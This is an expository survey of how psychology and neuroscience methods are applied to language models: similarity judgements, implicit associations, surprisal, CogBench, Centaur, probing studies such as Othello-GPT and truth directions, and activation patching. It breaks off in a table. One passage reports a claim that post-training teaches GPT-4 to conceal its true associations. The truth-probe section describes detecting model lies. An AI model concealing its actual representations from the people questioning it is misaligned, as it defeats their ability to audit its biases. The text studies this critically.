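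GPT-3 had learned only from text, so text must contain considerable information about colour and sound. GPT-4's training also included images, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colours than for pitch. The maps are weaker evidence about how a model stores this information, because a model could estimate how similar two colours are from the digits of their hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from books on music theory.

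Another of Marjieh's experiments suggests that a single map of colours isn't enough to predict a model's answers. GPT-4 chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, given as hex codes, in English and in Russian. In Russian it used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same in both languages.

Multidimensional scaling also assumes that similarity behaves like distance, and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that it often doesn't. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Two points close to a third can't be very far from each other, yet Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

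Tversky proposed comparing features instead:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Suppose θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Suppose also that the two countries share four features, and that North Korea has one feature of its own and China has six. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2 = −1.

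Ku and colleagues point out that this debate is relevant to language models because these models represent information as vectors. But a model that stores vectors doesn't have to treat similarity as symmetrical. An attention head compares the query of one token with the key of another, and swapping the tokens generally gives a different score. Researchers can look for such asymmetries by asking about each pair in both orders and comparing the two ratings rather than averaging them.

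### Word associations

Psychologists also infer how closely concepts are linked from how quickly people respond. In a study that Ku and colleagues describe, people reacted faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". One explanation is that people link singing directly to canaries but flying to birds in general, so the second sentence takes an extra step. The Implicit Association Test uses response times to study social attitudes, for example by comparing how quickly people respond when "Black" or "White" is paired with words like "wonderful" and "terrible". Psychologists use it to detect associations that people may not notice or may not want to admit.

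Response times are less useful for language models, because a transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, whatever the words mean. Bai and colleagues (2024, described in Ku and colleagues) therefore studied models' choices instead. In one prompt, they asked a model to assign words such as "home", "office", "parent", "management", "salary" and "wedding" to either Julia or Ben. GPT-4 often gave "home", "parent" and "wedding" to Julia and the words about work to Ben. But when the researchers asked it directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotyping.

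Ku and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that post-training teaches models to conceal their true representations. But post-training might have changed only the answers to direct questions, not the word choices, in which case neither response is the "true" one. The original test is also indirect because people can't easily control small differences in their response times, whereas the new test is an open choice between two names. A person who rejects the stereotype could still guess which assignment the researcher has in mind and give it.

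Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. A fast response to a stereotypical pair might reflect someone's own attitude, or only their familiarity with a stereotype common in their culture. Ku and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and co-authors that found links between test scores and behaviour that were weak on average. Familiarity is an especially plausible explanation for a language model, because it is pretrained to predict what people write.

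Whatever their cause, such associations do harm if they affect decisions, for example which of two equally qualified people a model recommends as a manager. Ku and colleagues report that the associations did affect models' decisions. This is better evidence of a practical problem than the word choices alone, and it doesn't depend on what the model represents internally.

### Surprisal and minimal pairs

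If researchers can get a model's word probabilities, they don't need to ask it for a judgement at all. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

and its unit is the bit. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Apart from the unit, this is the same quantity as the training loss on a token. Psychologists also use it to study reading, because people tend to read words with a high surprisal more slowly.

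To test a model's grammar, researchers compare minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the property they want to study. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Beginning of the sentence | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Surprisal of "are" | Surprisal of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
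| The key to the cabinets | 0.04 | 0.40 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

This model prefers the correct verb every time. Its preference for "is" after "the key" shows that it doesn't favour "are" everywhere. But after "the keys", the difference in surprisal between the two verbs is 6.9 bits when the nearer noun is plural and 5.6 bits when it is singular. The nearer noun therefore has some influence on the strength of the preference, which a test that counts only correct answers would miss. A phrase can also have a low surprisal because it is common, so researchers repeat the comparison with many different nouns.

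A researcher could instead ask the model which sentence is better English. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared asking with measuring probabilities directly, using Flan-T5 and GPT-3 models. The models' answers were generally less accurate than judgements based on the probabilities they assigned, and the two often disagreed. The two tended to disagree more when the question was less like ordinary next-word prediction.

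Some companies don't provide their models' word probabilities. Researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers, but this works poorly for rare words. A word with a probability of 0.01 will appear on average once in 100 runs, and often won't appear at all.

### Fitting a learning rate to a model's choices

A long series of choices contains information about strategy as well as success. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 language models seven experiments from psychology and calculated ten behavioural measures.

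| Experiment | What the measures describe |
|---|---|
| Judging which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior information; weight on new evidence |
| Choosing between slot machines for one round or six | Exploring the less familiar machine; exploring at random |
| Slot machines whose payouts change | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Slot machines in four casinos | Learning rate; optimism bias |
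| Two-step journeys to find treasure | Planning with knowledge of how the task works |
| Money now or later | Preference for immediate rewards |
| Inflating a balloon that may burst | Willingness to take risks |

In the casino experiment, each of four imaginary casinos has two machines that pay either one dollar or nothing. The model makes 96 choices, and before each one the prompt lists all the earlier results. To estimate its learning rate, the researchers fit a standard theory of learning to the choices. According to this theory, a player assigns each machine a value V and updates it after every result r:

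new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, determines how far the value moves towards the latest result. If a machine has a value of 0.5 and pays a dollar, the value rises to 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.1 and to 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.8. If the machine then pays nothing, the values fall to 0.495 and 0.18.

The theory also needs a rule that turns values into choices. The probability of playing the same machine again is

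1 / (1 + exp(−β(V − V′)))

where V′ is the value of the other machine and β sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Suppose V′ stays at 0.5.

| What has happened | Chance of playing the machine again if α = 0.1 and β = 40 | Chance if α = 0.8 and β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine paid out | 88% | 88% |
| It paid out, then paid nothing | 45% | 17% |

After a single win, a slow learner who is very sensitive to small differences behaves the same as a fast learner who is less sensitive, but the two behave differently after a subsequent loss. A fitting program compares many values of the learning rate (α) and sensitivity (β) over the whole series and keeps those that make the observed choices most probable. To measure optimism bias, Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted one learning rate for results that were better than expected and another for results that were worse, then subtracted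 the second from the first.

Most of the well-known models in the study had high learning rates and a strong optimism bias. When choosing between slot machines for one round or six, almost all of them earned more than people but explored less, so a high score didn't mean that they used the same strategy as people. In the balloon task, two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which differed only in post-training, earned about the same, but one always took the risk and the other never did. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and these results may not hold for current ones.

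The learning rate summarises how strongly recent results in the prompt affect the model's next choice. It isn't a setting inside the model, because the weights stay fixed during these experiments. Measures like this also might not apply outside the experiment. In people, risk-taking in the balloon task is correlated with risky behaviour in real life, but Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such a connection for language models.

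### Errors that suggest parallel processing

A system's mistakes can provide evidence about whether it processes several objects one by one or all at once. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by Campbell and colleagues (2024) on vision-language models, which combine a language model with a component that processes images. Like people, these models easily found an object that differed from the others in a single feature, such as a red shape among blue ones. They did worse when the object was defined by a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and their accuracy fell as the number of objects increased.

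They also made binding errors, attaching a feature of one object to another. For example, a person or model shown a red square and a blue circle might report a red circle. Such errors make sense if a system represents colours and shapes separately and processes all the objects together, because it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. A system that processed one object at a time would have no other object's features to mix in.

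The parallel explanation also predicts more errors when objects share more features, and Campbell's group found this pattern. Other possible reasons why crowded pictures are difficult, such as low image resolution, don't readily explain why the errors depend on shared features. Researchers could test the explanation further by cropping the picture to show the model one object at a time, which should remove most of the binding errors.

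### Centaur and its critics

Even a perfect fit between a theory and behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism. Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5 wins, loses and wins again. Updating after each result gives values of 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. Another player could remember the whole history and, before each choice, calculate a weighted average, with weights of 0.5 for the latest result, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the first result and 0.125 for the starting value. This also gives 0.6875, and the two methods agree for every possible series of results. A transformer could use something like the second method, because its attention heads can draw on all the earlier results in the prompt, and its choices would still fit the first method perfectly.

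The debate about Centaur raises this problem on a much larger scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur, a single model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments and rewrote them as text. They then added a small number of new weights to Llama 3.1 70B and trained these to predict the participants' choices.

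Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data the researchers had held back better than established cognitive models did, though each of those models was designed for a particular kind of task. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64 per cent instead of 57. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also predicted choices well when they changed the story around a task or added a third option to a choice between two.

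Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit those models to each person separately, but here the models had to predict the behaviour of people they had never been fitted to. Binz's group considered Centaur's success a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

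Some of the disagreement is about whether Centaur even behaves like a person. Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is much easier than producing a whole series of humanlike choices. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to a second machine for another 50 plays. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a program that uses that rule to make its own choices will play the first machine forever.

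Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind, in which the better machine changed after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the original Llama model did, but when it made its own choices it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, people explore more if they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in this task, but Namazova's group, using a different measure, found that it didn't respond to the number of rounds the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

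A second group of critics asks what information Centaur uses. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of four tasks on which Centaur predicted people's behaviour especially well.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it still beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| No instructions, but a description of each round | 4 of 4 |
| An instruction always to answer J, with the same description | 4 of 4 |
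| Only the series of choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. The result with only the choices is good evidence that it uses cues such as how often people repeat their last answer. The result with the misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Centaur's task is to predict what a participant did, and the earlier choices showed that the participant wasn't always answering J, so ignoring the instruction was the right way to predict the next choice. Centaur also did best with the original text in every task, so the instructions and descriptions did help it. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the test doesn't refute the wider project but shifts the burden of proof.

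Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to inferring mechanisms from behaviour. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but jet engines don't explain how birds fly. They gave five other language models information about the two-step treasure task, without training them on human choices, and report that some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If this is right, Centaur's special training wasn't necessary for its success on this task. But the other models are transformers too, so the result can't show that very different mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

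The comparison also has a technical weakness. The researchers couldn't obtain the models' probabilities, so they estimated them from 150 answers per choice, using a setting that makes a model pick its most probable answer nearly every time. A model that gives one option a probability of 60 per cent may then choose it all 150 times, which makes the estimate 100 per cent.

Centaur could be useful even if it works nothing like a mind. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers ran a series of experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. They report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also recommends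 such simulations, but says researchers must keep checking them against new human data.

Researchers can't tell how Centaur makes its predictions from their accuracy alone. A version that updates a running value and one that recalculates it from the whole history would make the same choices, but their activations should differ. Centaur's weights are public, so researchers can look for that difference inside the model.

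## Probing: reading information from a model's activations

If Centaur keeps a running value for each slot machine, that value should be somewhere in its activations. A researcher could look for it with a probe, a small classifier or formula trained to read one property from a model's activations. Unlike a map built from similarity ratings, a probe requires access to the model's weights.

### How a probe works

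Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural. She writes several thousand similar sentence beginnings and labels each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject. She varies the nearer noun independently, so that whether it is "cabinet" or "cabinets" does not predict the label. Then she runs each beginning through the model and saves the activations of the last token at one layer. She trains the probe to predict the labels from these activations, keeping the model's weights fixed. She then tests the probe on sentences with new nouns, because with the same nouns it could score well just by having learned which label goes with "keys".

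The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, W is a matrix of weights with one row per label, b is a vector with one number per label, and p is the list of probabilities for the labels. Suppose h is (2, 1), the row of W for "plural" is (1, 0), the row for "singular" is (−1, 1), and b is zero. Then Wh + b gives a score of 2 for "plural" and −1 for "singular", and softmax turns these scores into a probability of 95 per cent for "plural". To predict a quantity such as a latitude, researchers leave out the softmax and use Wh + b as the prediction.

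A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations must already contain the property, or something correlated with it, in a simple form. Nonlinear probes have an extra layer of units, so they can detect properties encoded in more complicated ways, but more of the computation needed to identify the property can then happen in the probe rather than the model.

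Neuroscientists use the same method on brains and call it decoding. For example, they scan people's brains while showing them pictures of faces and houses, then train a classifier to tell from the brain activity which kind of picture a person saw. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) points out that both fields infer what a system represents from how well such a classifier predicts. A model's activations are far easier to record than brain activity, but in both fields a classifier may find information that the rest of the system never uses.

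### Sentence structure

Some properties are harder to put into a few labels. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for whole grammatical trees. The tree for "The keys to the cabinet rattle" links "rattle" directly to "keys", although three words separate them, but not to the adjacent word "cabinet".

Their structural probe learns a matrix B that turns the activations of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, into a distance:

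distance² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training adjusts B to make the squared distance between two words as close as possible to the number of links between them in the tree. The researchers could then reconstruct most of the links in new sentences from the activations of ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. Networks with random weights gave much worse trees. The result shows that word vectors can contain the relations between words as well as facts about each word. However, both models are far smaller than current ones, and the probe learned from trees that linguists supplied.

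### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Working out a disc's current colour therefore requires following the moves made after it was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as the name of a square, such as C5. The model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, one of four possible first moves, did almost as well.

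The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, but about 25 per cent wrong on a network with random weights. The probe's own computation therefore can't account for most of its success.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With the new labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6 per cent of the squares, compared with 75 per cent with the old ones.

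The labels matter because a linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them. Let c be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when c × t = 1, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from c and t, even if the activations contain both numbers perfectly.

Both groups also changed the activations to test whether the model uses the board information in them. Li and colleagues altered them until the probe gave a different state for one square, then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, which can't have appeared in the model's training. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result more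 simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

These experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its moves, which Krakauer and colleagues doubted. But other things may affect them too. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty.

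Garg asked how much of the board one could predict without the model. He trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored all later changes of colour. They got 80 per cent of the squares right, more than the original linear probe. He calls this score a floor and measures a probe's success by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

share of the gap = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

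The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. For Othello it is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes more than 90 per cent of the gap, so the activations must contain the effect of the colour changes too.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. But Othello has fixed rules and a small, exact state, and the models trained only on millions of Othello games. Ordinary text usually describes only parts of a much messier world.

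### Maps in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of where places are in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

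For the model with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted the years in which historical figures died (R² of 0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89). Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate.

A probe can produce a map even if the model has none. Suppose the activations for "Lyon" encode only that Lyon is in France. The probe could store the latitude and longitude of the middle of France in its own weights, and do the same for every other country. Its predictions would then all be roughly right, even though the model's activations contained no coordinates.

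To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, the share was 7 per cent when the training included all countries and 16 per cent for places in a missing country. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence for a map, since the model could instead have separate features for larger regions that don't follow national borders.

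Place names also contain a good deal of information about location. A place whose name ends in "-shire", for example, is more likely to be in England than in Peru. Garg predicted the coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names and got an R² of 0.61 for the world. The probe on the largest model got 0.91, which closes about 77 per cent of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score of 1. For New York City, where many of the names contain a borough or a number, the letters alone gave 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The probe's 0.36 falls within that margin, so it is not evidence that the model contains a street map.

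### True and false statements

A probe that could show whether a model treats a statement as true would be useful for detecting lies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a signal of truth in Llama 2's activations, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". One of their probes subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the direction of truth, which requires no gradual training.

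A direction that appears to separate true statements from false ones might instead separate probable text from improbable text. To test this, the researchers included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which would make the statement false. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations. A probe that detects probability should therefore fail on one of the two sets.

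The direction also changed with the size of the model. In the version with 13 billion weights, the activations for true and false statements separated in one direction for "x is larger than y" and in the opposite direction for "x is smaller than y", as we would expect if the model represented which number was larger rather than whether the statement was true. In the version with 70 billion weights, they separated in the same direction for both kinds of statement.

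Testing a probe on a new subject is more informative than testing it on more statements of the same kind. Garg found that a classifier given only the wording gets 97 to 99 per cent of the number statements right, because their truth follows from the number words. When he trained it on number statements and tested it on Spanish translations, it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The published probes were right 97 per cent of the time in the same test. Marks and Tegmark report that they could make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the activations.

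This is strong evidence that Llama 2 has a general signal for the truth of simple statements. However, the researchers chose statements that nobody disputes, so a signal for "most people would agree with this" would give the same results. A lie detector would need to distinguish truth from common agreement.

The evidence is much weaker in a 2024 study by Chen and co-authors, whose probes read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama 2's chat version with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. According to Garg, a classifier working from the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them.

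### Control tasks

The probe may also learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it can do so. In their main experiment, probes had to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's activations. For the control task, the researchers gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb and "the" as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label.

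They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, in which probes had to find the word that each word depends on, a nonlinear probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

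Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

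A linear probe with a selectivity of 26 points may still rely on real grammatical information for most of its correct answers, because selectivity doesn't divide the probe's score into a part due to the model and a part due to the probe. The probe's ability to memorise random labels shows only that it could have got some of those answers by memorisation.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible probe for the control task memorises a list of words and their labels, so the task reveals little about how well a probe could learn real grammar from context.

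As Garg notes, Pimentel's group also pointed out that a model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, because the model computes them from the sentence. Researchers who only wanted to know whether the information is there could skip the model and probe the text. But a model can put information into a form that is easier to read, and most probing studies are about this.

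The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from the chains of thought of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes after shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes they examined scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

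### Measuring how easy the information is to read

Description-length probing directly measures how easily a probe can extract information from activations. For example, a sender and a receiver might both have the activations for 1,000 sentences, but only the sender knows whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. The sender has to transmit these labels in as few bits as possible. Each label takes as many bits as its surprisal under the receiver's probe.

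In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. The first batch has to go at the full price of one bit per label. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, which makes the next batch cheaper, and they repeat this until the end. With invented numbers, the total for two layers might be:

| Labels | Cost per label, layer A | Cost per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
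| Next 400 | 0.1 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Last 500 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Total | 190 bits | 470 bits |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the probe on layer B needs many more examples to get there. Random labels also take many bits to send, because knowing one word's label doesn't help predict the next one's. Another version of the method also counts the complexity of the probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. They argue that it distinguishes real labels from random ones without having to choose the probe's size carefully, as selectivity requires. The method still measures how easily a particular kind of probe can read the information. The model's next layer has its own weights, so information that is hard for the probe to read may be easy for that layer to use, or the reverse.

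### What a failed probe shows

A low probe score is poor evidence that a model lacks some information. Othello-GPT represented the board accurately, but the first linear probes scored low because they used the wrong labels. A probe may also score low because the information is in a nonlinear form or because the probe had too few training examples.

The information may also be at a different layer or token from the one probed. Marks and Tegmark found that information about a whole statement tends to collect at its full stop. When Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of newspaper headlines, their probes did better on a full stop added after the headline than on its last word. A researcher who had recorded activations only at the last word would have underestimated how much information about the date the model contained.

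Researchers also have to think of a property before they can train a probe for it. Barez and colleagues describe a newer method without this limitation, the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many prompts. It then uses the result to list the tokens that the current activations make more likely. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the lists were most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. But each entry is a single token, so an idea that takes several tokens to write may be hard to recognise.

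### Fragility: when accuracy stops changing

When researchers apply a probe to a series of checkpoints, its accuracy often rises early in the model's training and then stays the same, though the model may still be changing in ways the probe can't detect. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes also measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate. Reblitz-Richardson trains the probe as usual, then adds increasing random noise to the test activations until accuracy falls below 60 per cent. He calls this noise level the critical noise, and a low value means that the representation is fragile.

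He tested 37 checkpoints from the early training of a 2025 version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights. He used probes to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". The probes' average accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and hardly changed after that, but the critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000. The representation seemed to become much more fragile over that period.

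Most of this change came from the size of the activations. Suppose the two kinds of sentence are at +1 and −1 along the probe's direction in one layer, and at +8 and −8 in another. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 reduces accuracy to about 63 per cent in the first layer but leaves it above 99 per cent in the second, even if the second layer's activations are just the first layer's multiplied by eight. In OLMo 2, activations were about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to the same average size, the critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0.

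One comparison still showed a difference after this correction. He trained copies of an early checkpoint further on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on texts by Darwin. The probes were about equally accurate on all three copies, at 74 to 75 per cent. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with a rescaled critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. But the 95 per cent interval for its difference from the copy trained on fables barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.91). He also trained only one copy on each kind of text, so another random seed might give a different order. Fragility could be useful for comparing representations of the same scale, but there is little evidence yet that it reveals developmental changes that can't be seen in accuracy.

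The same study has a stronger result, measured by ordinary accuracy. Since "betrayed" is negative in any context, a probe can label the first set of sentences from single words, without information about the act as a whole. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother, where the moral difference depends on the context. He trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished model, the probes were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the words. The model's activations therefore contain information about the moral character of an act beyond the words used to describe it.

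### When information counts as a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more than information before they call something a representation. Tree rings, for example, contain information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use them as a record of the weather. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) applies this idea to language models. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it contains information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

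Probes are mainly evidence for the first condition, and even there they need controls, because an untrained network can meet it. Linear probes on Li and colleagues' untrained network, which had random weights, got about 73 per cent of the Othello squares right, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing "empty". Even a random network preserves some information about the moves it receives.

Misrepresentation matters because a state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Suppose a probe outputs "singular" after "The keys to the cabinet". The probe may have made a mistake, or the model may have registered the subject as singular. The second explanation becomes more plausible if the model continues with "is" whenever the probe outputs "singular" for a plural subject. The probe's average accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers have to compare its errors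 with the model's errors on the same sentences.

Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The probes read the board almost perfectly, and when the researchers put a false board into the activations, the model's moves fitted the false board. The evidence for maps in Llama 2 is weaker, because accurate coordinates don't show that the model uses them to answer a question about travel or distance. To find out, researchers have to change the activations, for example with activation patching, and see whether the answers change.

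## Interventions: changing activations to test causes

Researchers have also long asked whether brains use the information they contain. A brain region that becomes more active whenever people see faces may help them recognise faces, or it may only receive the result from another region.

Neuroscientists have two classic ways to test whether a brain region plays a causal role in behaviour. In a lesion study, they examine what people can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. In 1861, Paul Broca described a man who seemed to understand speech but could say little more than "tan", and an autopsy showed damage to his left frontal lobe. In a stimulation study, doctors pass a weak electric current through a region. In 2012, when Josef Parvizi and co-authors stimulated regions that respond to faces, their patient said that the face of the person in front of him was changing shape. A lesion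 can show that a behaviour depends on a region, and stimulation can show that activity there is enough to alter the behaviour.

Brain lesions in humans are accidental, differ from patient to patient, and often affect several regions at once. In a language model, a researcher can switch off a single attention head and then restore it.

### Activation patching

Removing a component is a crude test, because later layers may depend on its usual output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Activation patching makes a smaller change. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", and saves the activations. Next, she runs it on an altered prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Finally, she runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one activation, such as the output of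 one attention head, with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

As a measure, she can use the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The effect of the patch is

recovered share = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the clean run gives 4, the altered run −2 and the patched run 2.5. The recovered share is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this activation restores three quarters of the difference between the clean and altered runs. The shares of several components don't have to add up to 1. For instance, if one head passes its result to another, patching either may restore most of the difference.

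Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the clean one. The two directions give different results when several heads work together:

| How two heads produce the answer | One clean activation in the altered run | One altered activation in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Restores the answer | Has little effect |
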